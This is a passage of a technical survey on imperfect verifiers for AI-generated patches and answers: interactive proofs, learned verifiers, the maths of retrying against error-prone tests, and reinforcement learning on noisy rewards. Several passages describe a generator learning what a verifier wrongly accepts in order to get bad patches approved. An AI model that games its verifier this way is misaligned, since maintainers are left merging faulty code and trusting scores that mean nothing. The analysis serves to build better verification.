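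The proof of the first result uses games in which the verifier, Arthur, sends only random bits, and the prover, Merlin, replies. Every interactive proof has an equivalent in this form. Suppose Arthur sends k bits in total and the chance of a wrong verdict is at most ε in either direction, with ε below 1/(3k). Repetition can make ε that small. In the new game, Merlin first names k strings of k bits, called shifts. The two then play k copies of the original game at once. Arthur sends one random string r. In each copy, his bits are those of r, flipped wherever that copy's shift has a 1. He accepts if at least one copy ends in acceptance.

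When the claim is true, Merlin can choose shifts that never fail. If he chose them at random, all k copies would fail on a given r with probability at most εᵏ. There are 2ᵏ possible strings r, so the probability that all k copies fail on any of them is at most (2ε)ᵏ, which is far below 1. So some set of shifts works for every r, and Merlin has the computing power to find it.

When the claim is false, Merlin can choose any shifts he likes, but a random string with fixed bits flipped is still random. He therefore wins any given copy with probability at most ε, even if his answers in one copy depend on the others. His chance of winning at least one copy is at most kε, which is below 1/3. With k = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the false rejection probability falls from 0.1% to zero, while the bound on false acceptance rises from 0.1% to 10%. Playing the new game three times and requiring Merlin to win each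 time brings that bound back to 0.1%. The false rejection probability stays at zero because an honest Merlin always wins.

Recent work on quantum proofs, in which the verifier has a quantum computer, makes a similar trade-off. Perfect completeness was already known to be possible with three or more messages, and Liu and Vidick (2026) proved it possible with one or two in *Achieving perfect completeness for one- and two-message quantum proof systems*. In the two-message case, their construction can raise the soundness error from 1/3 to as much as 0.993, and repetition then has to reduce it.

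The second result has a shorter proof. Suppose a verifier never accepts a false claim, whatever its coin tosses. Then the record of one accepting conversation, together with the coin tosses, proves the claim. Anyone can replay the conversation, confirm that the verifier would have sent those messages, and see that it accepted. Such a record exists exactly when the claim is true, so it is a certificate of the kind that defines NP, and interaction and randomness don't let the verifier check any claims outside NP.

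A verifier that tolerates a small soundness error can check much more. Interactive proofs then exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Theorists believe this class is much larger than NP. In this theory, a better protocol can remove false rejection, but checking claims that have no short certificate requires tolerating a small risk of false acceptance.

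Furer and colleagues also argue that perfect guarantees are preferable in practice because they do not depend on the quality of the verifier's coin flips. In the graph test, an honest prover passes however bad the flips are, whereas a prover with a false claim will pass every round if it can predict them.

The perfect-completeness result does not carry over to learned verifiers, such as a model that reviews patches. The construction removes rejections caused by unlucky coin flips by letting Merlin choose shifts that avoid them. If a model rejects every patch written in an unfamiliar style, regardless of the coin flips, no shift will help. The construction also accepts if any of k copies accepts, which is safe only because ε bounds the chance that any possible Merlin gets a false claim accepted. If a reviewer with f = 5% made independent random errors, accepting any patch it approved at least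 once in ten readings would raise f to 40%. If its errors are systematic, a generator that has learned what triggers them can get a bad patch approved in one reading.

A proof checker such as Lean is a practical counterpart to perfect soundness. It accepts or rejects a written proof without using randomness, and a project's maintainers can require a formal proof with each patch. The guarantee then covers only the formal statement.

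### Provers of limited power

Real provers have limited computing power, so a verifier can settle for a weaker guarantee called computational soundness, which covers only provers that run in polynomial time (their running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem). Convincing proofs of false claims may exist, but finding one would take more computation than any real prover can do. *VRMaaS* (2026) gives the standard terms, in which a proof is sound against every prover and an argument only against computationally limited ones.

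A typical argument starts from a result about probabilistically checkable proofs. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) explain in *State of the Art Report* that any mathematical proof can be encoded so that a verifier can check it by reading only a few randomly chosen places. The encoding spreads any error across much of the proof, so a few random checks are likely to find it. But if the prover keeps the long proof and sends only the places that the verifier asks about, it can make up each answer after hearing the question. To prevent this, the verifier first requires a hash of the whole proof, a short string computed from it, and later checks each answer against the hash. Because the hash is shorter than the proof, some proofs must share a hash, and a prover with unlimited computing power could find them and switch between them. For a good 256-bit hash, finding one such pair would take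 about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

Accepting the weaker guarantee can reduce the work of verification. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study how a verifier can check computations that call on an outside source of answers, such as human judgement, while rarely consulting that source itself. They use a single prover, unlike work on debate. No protocol can do this for every computation, so they assume that the result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers changed. The verifier can then spot-check the answers. Their computationally sound protocol needs roughly 1/ε consultations and a fixed number of rounds. For soundness against provers with unlimited computing power, the number of consultations also grows with the number of layers in which one question depends on earlier answers, and the number of rounds grows with the depth of the computation.

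Robustness is a demanding assumption. One of the paper's motivating examples is a long legal contract in which a human would have to judge every passage. The verdict that all 10,000 passages are correct depends on each of them, so it is not robust. The paper suggests adding redundancy, such as taking the majority answer of several people. But if three people judge each passage, two changed answers about the same passage can still reverse the verdict. Two answers in 30,000 means that 1/ε exceeds 15,000, so the verifier would need about half as many human answers as it would to check everything. Spot checks are much better suited to a question such as whether most of the contract is acceptable.

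Computational soundness also differs from the observation that no current model can fool a particular reviewer. That observation depends on the abilities of today's generators, so a new model can overturn it. Computational soundness depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem, such as finding two proofs with the same hash, that researchers have worked on for years. The problem stays hard even for a more capable model unless someone discovers a much better method.

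These arguments usually establish that a computer ran a given program correctly. Woodcock and colleagues distinguish this from showing that the program does what its designers wanted. *VRMaaS* applies these arguments to reward models, which score the outputs of other models during training, and ties each service to a specific set of model weights. A customer could then be sure that a score came from the promised reward model, but if that model overrated a bad patch, the high score would still come with a valid proof.

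### Models that prove their answers

A model that scores 90% on an algebra benchmark may still answer a particular user's question incorrectly. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose training a model to give an answer and then convince a verifier, through an interactive proof, that the answer is correct. They keep the full soundness condition, which requires that the verifier accept any wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the input or prover. They relax completeness because they cannot expect training to produce a perfectly honest prover, and an almost honest one may fail completely. A model is β-Self-Proving if it convinces the verifier with probability at least β, averaged over inputs from a given distribution.

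If a model convinces the verifier on a share β of inputs, and the verifier accepts wrong answers on at most a share s of inputs, the model must be right on at least β − s of them. Suppose β is 60% and s is one in a million. The model then answers at least 59.9999% of inputs correctly, and at most one in 600,000 of its accepted answers is wrong. The user can calculate these figures by counting acceptances, without an answer key. An estimate of f from past patches doesn't allow this calculation for a new coding model.

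The guarantee requires a verifier written by hand for one well-defined task, with a soundness error proved to be small. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts this reliance on hand-crafted verifiers with its own approach, which also trains the verifier. Amit and colleagues tested their training methods on a simple arithmetic task. In principle, the theory covers any problem in PSPACE, but "this patch fixes the reported fault" is not a mathematical claim until someone specifies what the fault is and what counts as fixing it.

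A project's false rejection rate can be far above the completeness error, because it includes every failure of the actual prover. Shu and colleagues measured how well current models can act as provers. Their interactive protocols have a completeness error of at most 10⁻¹⁰ and the same soundness error as about 23 rounds of the graph test. Every claim in the benchmark was true, so an ideal prover would almost never fail. Over three runs, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 21 of the 40 interactive cases, and one using the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra passed about nine. A gate that required these proofs would have rejected nearly half of Sol's true claims and more than three quarters of Terra's.

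Some of these failures had little to do with mathematics. Sol had identified the right method in eight of the cases it failed, and Terra in seven. In a separate experiment, practical advice, such as keeping a record of the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's passes from 9 to 14. An explanation of how each problem was built, with a strategy for solving it, raised them to 22. Neither change affected the soundness error, which depends only on the protocol. The benchmark contained no false claims, so it did not test that error experimentally.

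### Verifiers that learn from examples

A learned verifier can come with a guarantee even when nobody can write a verifier by hand, though the guarantee is narrower. Balcan and colleagues analyse verifiers that learn to check step-by-step reasoning. The weakest kind, which they call simple verifiers, learns from reasoning with its first faulty step marked, and has an error rate of at most ε on new reasoning from the same source. If the learner chooses from a finite list H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, it needs about (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples to reach that error rate with probability 1 − δ. With a million candidates, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, it needs about 1,700 examples.

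This guarantee can fail once a generator responds to the verdicts. When the verifier rejects a step, the generator may keep trying replacements until one passes. These replacements no longer come from the source that supplied the training examples, so the 1% figure doesn't cover them.

Trustable verifiers, the stronger kind, must reject all faulty reasoning on most problems. The average is now only over problems, so the generator may write anything in response to each one. If every problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all, the same formula applies, so about 1,700 problems suffice. The extra strength comes from treating every wrong next step, at every point in a correct solution, as a negative example. With 1,000 possible steps and a single correct solution 20 steps long, one problem yields almost 20,000 negative examples. This requires a finite set of steps,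 which free-form text provides only if someone divides it into steps and limits its length. The guarantee also has a gap that interactive proofs do not have, because someone who can choose the problem may pick one of the few on which the verifier is unsound.

When problems have many correct solutions and the learner sees only one of them, chosen at random, Balcan and colleagues have it accept reasoning only if every candidate verifier consistent with the examples accepts it, like the cautious learner in *Verify to Amplify*. If the list of candidates includes a perfect verifier, this learner never accepts faulty reasoning on any problem, but it may reject correct reasoning. In their analysis, the number of examples needed to accept at least 90% of correct solutions on 99% of problems grows in proportion to the number of candidates instead of its logarithm. For a million candidates, that means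 roughly 700 million examples, and for some lists no method can do much better. If the list has no perfect verifier, the learner may accept faulty reasoning, and its training examples would not reveal this because they are all correct solutions.

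## What happens when a rejected generator may try again?

When a test suite rejects a patch, the project can keep asking the coding model for another until one passes. This is called resampling or rejection sampling. In best-of-N selection, a common alternative, the model writes a fixed number N of patches and the gate takes the one the verifier scores highest. Both methods use more computing power to get better results from the same model.

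More tries raise coverage, the probability that at least one output is good, but the verifier still has to identify a good one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. With enough samples from a small Llama model, coverage reached 98%, but the most common answer was right only about 43% of the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that coverage is limited only by what the model can produce, while a majority vote succeeds only on problems where the most common answer is right. A verifier can close the gap between the two to the extent that its verdicts are correct.

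### The success formula

Suppose that each patch the model writes for a given fault is good with probability p, independently of the others. On each try, the verifier accepts a good patch with probability a = p(1 − r) and a bad one with probability (1 − p)f. It therefore accepts something with probability s = a + (1 − p)f. The probability that it rejects all N patches is (1 − s)ᴺ. Whichever try passes first, the accepted patch is good with probability a/s, because earlier rejections have no effect on it. Therefore

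success after N tries = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Iyengar proves the same formula for a gate that collects all N patches and picks one at random from those that pass. More tries bring the second factor closer to 1, but the success rate cannot exceed a/s, the precision, which does not depend on N. In the running example, with p = 30%, f = 5% and r = 10%, that limit is 88.5%. Success reaches 86% after ten tries, so further tries add little.

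The ceiling is much lower on a hard task. If only 1% of the model's patches are good, the same verifier accepts a good patch on 0.9% of tries and a bad one on 4.95%, so the ceiling is about 15%. With unlimited tries, the project merges a bad patch about 85% of the time. A verifier that never accepts a bad patch but rejects half of the good ones has a ceiling of 100%. It needs 200 tries on average to find a good patch, while a perfect verifier would need 100.

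| Tries | f = 5%, r = 10%: good / bad patch merged | f = 0, r = 50%: good / bad patch merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% / 5.0% | 0.5% / 0% |
| 10 | 7.0% / 38.3% | 4.9% / 0% |
| 100 | 15.3% / 84.4% | 39.4% / 0% |
| 1,000 | 15.4% / 84.6% | 99.3% / 0% |

With up to 25 tries, the verifier with f = 5% delivers slightly more good patches because it rejects fewer of them. A benchmark that counted only successes would rank it first over that range, although by the 25th try it has accepted a bad patch about two thirds of the time.

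If the model cannot fix the fault at all, every acceptance is false. With f = 5%, the probability that at least one bad patch passes in N tries is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which exceeds one half after 14 tries. Capping f therefore does not cap how often a fault ends in a bad merge. To keep that probability below 1% over 100 tries, f must be about 0.01%. These figures assume independent tries, and a generator that learns from the verdicts may need far fewer tries to get a bad patch accepted.

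Errors compound across the steps of a job, as they did for the feature that relied on five merged patches. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive how many errors and retries result when an imperfect verifier checks each step taken by an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools. If errors are independent and 88.5% of the steps the verifier accepts are correct, an agent that retries each of 20 steps until it passes gets all 20 right only about 9% of the time, and further retries cannot raise that figure.

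### How many tries are worthwhile?

Suppose a good merge gains the project 1 point and a bad one loses it c points. Each try on a given fault has an expected value of a − (1 − p)fc. The project should keep trying until something passes if this value is positive, and should not start if it is negative. For the hard task above, the expected value is negative once c exceeds 0.18.

In practice, nobody knows p for a new fault, and each rejection is evidence that the fault is hard, so the best number of tries can be finite even when computing power is free. Stroebl and colleagues showed this in their experiment with penalties, which used HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. They drew 200 programs per problem from each model and replayed them in 1,000 random orders. With a penalty of 4 points for a false acceptance, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code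 Llama models they plotted.

A simple model in their appendix shows the mechanism. It uses figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and divides problems into easy and hard ones. The easy ones make up 58% of the total, and the model solves them on 87% of tries. It solves the hard ones on 13% of tries. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones. Starting with 1,000 problems, this gives:

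| Try | Problems still open | Accepted on this try: correct / incorrect | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 559 / 110 | 84% |
| 2 | 331 | 85 / 61 | 58% |
| 3 | 184 | 28 / 39 | 42% |
| 4 | 117 | 16 / 25 | 38% |

The first try solves most of the easy problems, so 83% of the remaining problems are hard. If an incorrect program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second try is worthwhile but a third is not. If the harm is twice the benefit, the project should stop after one try. If it is ten times the benefit, even the first try does more harm than good. Precision on each problem stays the same from try to try, but overall precision falls because the remaining problems are the ones with low precision.

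The size of this effect varied between models. The share of accepted programs that were incorrect rose steeply with the number of tries for Llama 3.1 70B, but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families. Many more tries were worthwhile for those two families when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier had accepted at least one answer and rejected at least one. Human experts rechecked a sample of accepted answers and judged 28% wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. When two language models rechecked the answers, the share judged wrong also rose with the number of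 attempts, but it was far lower, at most 24% in the hardest group.

A project can use this pattern because it can observe how often patches pass, even when it doesn't know which are good. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of bad patches (f = 5%) and never rejects a good one. If half of the patches for a fault pass, about 5% of those that pass are bad. If only one in 16 passes, 79% of those that pass are bad. When the pass rate is close to f, nearly every accepted patch is bad, and the project should stop retrying or have a person check the patch.

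### Can a weak generator catch up with a strong one?

Retries are attractive partly because many attempts by a cheap model might match one attempt by an expensive model, but the ceiling limits this. In the running example, a coding model with 100 good patches in 1,000 had a precision of 67%, so resampling against the same tests can't make it more than 67% reliable. A stronger model that writes a good patch 70% of the time would be more reliable on its first attempt.

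Stroebl and colleagues found such pairs among real models. They estimated each model's ceiling on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of simple programming problems, using their larger set of tests to judge correctness. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and several had ceilings below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. The effect came mainly from problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct. Better tests would therefore raise the ceiling, though developers may not know which of their tests are poor.

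Iyengar (2026) reanalysed these programs and reports that f rises with the generator's ability. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of incorrect programs that the ordinary tests accepted ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between f and single-attempt accuracy was 0.97 for these models and 0.95 for ten models on MBPP. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the original study's ceilings measure a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that are correct.

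A higher f on its own would lower the ceiling, but a stronger model can still have a higher ceiling because it writes far fewer incorrect programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with f = 1.5%, and a strong one is right 90% of the time with f = 31%. If the tests accept every correct program, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are incorrect, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The tests accept a larger share of the strong model's incorrect programs, presumably because its mistakes are subtler.

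A project that replaces its coding model should therefore measure f again. For verifiers that give scores, adjusting the threshold may be enough. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, nine did, which is what chance would produce.

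### The strict end of the ROC curve

With a scoring verifier, the project can use extra tries in another way, by raising the threshold and waiting longer for a patch that passes. This changes f and r, so the ceiling moves too. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out how far it can rise. As the threshold approaches the level at which nothing passes, both acceptance rates usually shrink to zero, and what matters is the ratio between them. This ratio is the slope of the ROC curve at its origin, the bottom left corner. If the slope is m, accuracy approaches

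pm/(pm + 1 − p).

The verifier can multiply the generator's odds of being right by at most m, provided that the curve never gets steeper further along. With p = 1% and m = 18, this again limits accuracy to about 15%. Reaching 90% would require an m of 891, meaning that at its strictest settings the verifier accepts good patches 891 times as often as bad ones. If some good patches score higher than every bad one, the curve starts above the origin, and the project can reach 100% accuracy with a finite average number of tries.

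Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection approaches the same limit as resampling. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, more samples never reduce the accuracy of either method, and resampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. However, the number of samples that resampling needs for a particular question is unpredictable. Once a patch has passed a fixed threshold, further samples for that fault are wasted. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first acceptance saved 5% to 25% of the sampling budget without lowering success.

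Results with few samples reveal little about the limit. With two samples, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on p and the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random good output scores higher than a random bad one, counting ties as half. Suppose one verifier recognises half of the good patches and gives everything else the same lower score. Another recognises half of the bad patches and gives everything else the same higher score. The area is 0.75 for both. With p = 30%, best-of-N selection gives:

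| Patches sampled | Accuracy if the verifier recognises half of the good ones | Accuracy if it recognises half of the bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 63.5% | 45.9% |
| 10 | 83.8% | 46.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 46.2% |

As strict gates, the verifier in the middle column has f = 0 and r = 50%, and the one on the right has f = 50% and r = 0. Both have a Youden's index, J, of 0.5. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* uses J to express the gap between the accuracy of resampling and perfect accuracy, which in the simplest case is (1 − p)(1 − pJ/s). This gives a gap of zero for the verifier that recognises good patches and 54 percentage points for the one that recognises bad ones. Retries need a low f more than a low r, so a high index alone doesn't make a verifier suitable for them.

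Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any nonzero accuracies a project has observed up to a given number of samples, there is a verifier consistent with them whose accuracy approaches 0% as samples increase, and another whose accuracy approaches 100%. If the curve must be concave, accuracy cannot decline later, but it may still stay where it is or rise to 100%.

They tested the theory with small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics questions, using other models from the same families as verifiers. On individual questions, they estimated the ROC curve from 1,000 scored answers and predicted accuracy closely. For one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same with every verifier up to three samples, then diverged. Across GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, a verifier with 4 billion parameters matched one with 32 billion at low budgets but fell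 behind at higher ones. A project that compared the two only at low budgets would have seen no reason to choose the larger one.

Forecasts are more accurate when they use direct measurements of the verifier's errors. Iyengar fitted one forecast to success rates from 32 samples per problem and another to the generator's and verifier's measured rates, then compared both with results for up to 8,192 samples. With a simulated verifier, the forecast fitted to success rates kept rising and was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the other. The gap was much smaller with real tests on programming problems, where the errors were 2.8 and 2.1 points.

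### When a retry does not make up for a rejection

The argument that false rejections merely lead to extra tries holds only if the generator can try again. Iyengar tested a language model as a verifier of patches that an agent wrote for real software faults from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. When the agent had one attempt per fault, submitting every patch resolved 32.5% of the faults. Submitting only the patches that the verifier scored at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent could not replace them. The best policy was to use no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This comparison treats a wrong patch as no worse than no patch. If wrong patches do harm, the filter may be worthwhile even with one attempt.

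A retry can also replace a good output with a bad one. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) analyses a system that flags suspicious answers and replaces each with a new attempt. This helps when a wrong answer is replaced with a right one and does harm when a right answer is replaced with a wrong one. Only about 12% of the retries on wrong answers succeeded, so at least 85.9% of the flagged answers had to be wrong for retrying to help overall. The actual share was 87.6%, but none of the policies built on the detector improved accuracy significantly. With a perfect detector, the system would have gained at most 58 more correct answers, compared with about 415 if retries had always repaired wrong answers. Keeping the first answer for comparison could have reduced the damage from mistaken flags.

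More seriously, retries do not help if the verifier rejects every good answer to a particular question. Suppose a test demands an exact error message and every correct patch words it differently. Then r is 100% for this fault, so a and the ceiling are both zero. If 30% of the patches are correct and f is 5%, the chance that a bad patch passes is 51% after 20 tries and keeps rising, because no correct patch can pass first and end the retries.

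An average r does not reveal this problem. A verifier with f = 0 and r = 50% might reject half of the good patches for every fault, in which case retries eventually fix all the faults that the model can fix. Or it might reject all the good patches for half of the faults and none for the rest, in which case retries never fix more than half of the faults. Error rates do vary between tasks. Iyengar found that the verifier for SWE-bench patches was more lenient on easy faults. Estimating the verifier's error rates separately for each fault reduced the forecast error from 5.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

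Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether verifiers ever reject every correct solution in practice, but their appendix describes an apparent example. On 28 MBPP problems, every program from any model that had passed the ordinary tests failed the larger set of tests. They traced this mainly to a fault in the code that compared outputs, which raised errors on large numbers, and excluded these problems. They also excluded problems on which programs that passed the larger set failed the ordinary tests, so in their experiments they treat the verifier as never rejecting a correct program. A project that required programs to pass the larger set before merging could have retried those 28 problems indefinitely without merging a correct program. A limit on tries would expose such a fault sooner, if a maintainer then read some of the rejected patches.

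## What happens when a generator is trained on the verifier's verdicts?

When a project resamples, the coding model stays the same, so a wrong verdict affects only the patch it judges. If developers also train the model on the verdicts, the model writes more of the kinds of patch the verifier accepts and fewer of the kinds it rejects. A wrong verdict can then affect every later patch.

Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3, and note that most open reasoning models now rely on the method. In the usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of patches for the same fault. Each patch gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if the verifier rejects it. To calculate a patch's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward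 from the patch's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model to make patches with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two patches in a group of eight pass, those two each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

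### Random errors

Suppose the verifier's errors are random, meaning that they don't depend on what a patch looks like. A good patch then earns an average reward of 1 − r, and a bad one earns f. The average over all patches is the acceptance rate, s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f. Subtracting s leaves (1 − p)(1 − f − r) for a good patch and −p(1 − f − r) for a bad one. The difference between these is J = 1 − f − r, which is Youden's index. In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(s(1 − s)), so

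average advantage of good patches − average advantage of bad patches = J/σ.

For the verifier in the running example, with 300 good patches in 1,000, this gap is 1.85. With a perfect verifier it would be 2.18, so the errors weaken the learning signal by about 15%.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn the gap into an equation for the course of training. In their simplest version, the model has one adjustable number, the log-odds of writing a good patch. Each update moves the log-odds in proportion to p(1 − p) times the gap, and p responds with a further factor of p(1 − p). With a learning rate of η, p therefore changes at the rate

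η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)².

Every factor except J is positive while p is between 0 and 1, so the model improves if J is positive, gets worse if J is negative, and drifts if J is zero. Random errors therefore slow learning but don't change where the model ends up, as long as J stays above zero. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5. If the model never writes a good patch, p stays at zero because the verifier has no good patches to reward.

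This conclusion depends on training for an unlimited number of steps without a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Many developers include that penalty. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller J moves that point closer to the original model. Random errors therefore lower the final accuracy as well as the speed of training.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the verdicts from each problem's tests as correct, then flipped them at random with chosen probabilities. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run.

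| f | r | J | Problems solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. Training was too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

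### Are the two errors interchangeable?

The two rows with J = 0.3 show that J is not all that matters, because false acceptances did more harm than the same percentage of false rejections. The model gained 3.2 points when all the errors were false rejections and 1.8 when they were all false acceptances. Rad and colleagues say this result is supported by their theory, which predicts that the remaining errors shrink in proportion to 1/t² after t steps if r is zero, but only to 1/t if r is above zero. As printed, those rates imply the opposite, since they make learning slower when there are false rejections.

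The standard deviation σ explains this better. When few programs are good, false acceptances make the rewards vary much more than false rejections do, so dividing by σ leaves a smaller gap. If every problem were as hard as the average one was before training, the gap in large groups would be 0.68 with only false acceptances and 1.56 with only false rejections. In groups of eight, which Rad and colleagues used, it would be 0.60 and 0.75. The difference is smaller because, with r = 70%, nearly three quarters of these groups contain no accepted program. Once more than half of the programs are good, the order reverses and false rejections leave the smaller gap. By this argument, random false acceptances harm training more than random false rejections do on hard tasks, and less on easy ones.

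Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, describe a kind of error for which the two rates are exactly interchangeable. For each group of programs, they toss two weighted coins. With probability r, the verifier fails all the good programs in the group, and with probability f, it passes all the bad ones. There are three possible results:

- Neither happens, with probability (1 − r)(1 − f), and the advantages are correct.
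- Both happen, with probability rf, and every advantage changes sign.
- Exactly one happens, with probability r + f − 2rf. All programs then get the same reward, and the group teaches the model nothing.

Swapping f and r leaves all three probabilities unchanged. At f = 40% and r = 5%, for example, 57% of groups are correct, 2% are reversed and 41% are useless. The percentages are the same at f = 5% and r = 40%. On average, the signal is again J times the clean one.

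Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with 25 combinations of false acceptance and false rejection rates. The table gives the highest average share of unit tests passed on 90 held-out problems, after a small deduction for answers without a code block.

| | f = 5% | f = 15% | f = 30% | f = 40% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| r = 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
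| r = 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| r = 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| r = 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

Clean training reached 0.900. Ten pairs of settings differ only in that the false acceptance and false rejection rates are swapped. The setting with more false rejections did better in six pairs, worse in three and equally well in one, and no difference exceeded 2.6 points. Nearly all these figures come from a single run with the same random seed, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

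The grid does not show that the errors are interchangeable in general. Plesner and colleagues point out that their design could not have revealed a difference between them, because swapping the two rates does not change the signal. The design also kept the deduction for a missing code block free of errors, which helps explain why the score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.781 even in the corner of the grid where J is zero.

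Their other experiments show that both the rate and the arrangement of random errors matter. When they reversed all the verdicts in a group together, the score late in training fell from 0.890 to 0.884 with 20% of groups reversed and to 0.806 with 40%. When they reversed 10% of verdicts one program or one test at a time, the best score was about 0.86, compared with 0.89 when they reversed 10% of whole groups. Reversing whole groups leaves the comparisons within each group either all intact or all inverted, whereas scattered errors can reorder the programs within every group.

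### How much random error can training tolerate?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on the benchmark MATH-500, compared with 76% after clean training. The model learned nothing when the rewards were flipped for half of the questions, which makes J zero. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they were flipped for only 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

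Other results also vary between models. The survey reports that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), who used a fixed number of passes through the data and a penalty for moving away from the original model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) improved a Qwen mathematics model by 21 points on MATH-500 with entirely random rewards, for which J is zero, but Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Some researchers attribute this to a part of the algorithm that amplifies the model's existing habits, while others suspect that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so the reported tolerance for random errors may be partly a property of that family.

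### Correcting for known error rates

A team that knows its verifier's false acceptance rate f and false rejection rate r can correct the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two methods. One, the backward correction, replaces each reward R with (R − f)/(1 − f − r). With f = 5% and r = 10%, an accepted patch gets 1.118 and a rejected one gets −0.059. A good patch passes 90% of the time and a bad one 5%, so their average rewards are exactly 1 and 0. But this method requires both rates, and it divides by J = 1 − f − r. At J = 0.1, the rewards for an accepted patch and a rejected one differ by 10 points, so individual verdicts make training erratic.

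The forward correction requires only r. It multiplies the update for an accepted patch by r and the update for a rejected one by r − 1. With r = 10%, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for a good patch and −J for a bad one. On average, the updates for bad patches make them less likely, and the updates for good patches cancel out. The share of good patches still rises because the probabilities have to add up to 1. f affects only how strongly bad patches are pushed down.

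Both weights equal the original reward minus the constant 1 − r, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average direction of learning. The forward correction can therefore change the size and variability of the updates, but it can't recover information lost through the verifier's errors. GRPO would cancel the backward correction because it subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues avoid this by adding the corrected values after that step.

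To estimate r, the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, a project can have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers during training. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 200 of 1,000 answers and rejects 800. If the model rechecks 80 of the rejected answers and judges five of them correct, about 50 of the 800 were probably correct. Adding the 200 accepted answers gives about 250 correct answers in total, so r is about 50/250, or 20%. This assumes that the checker's acceptances and the small model's verdicts are correct.

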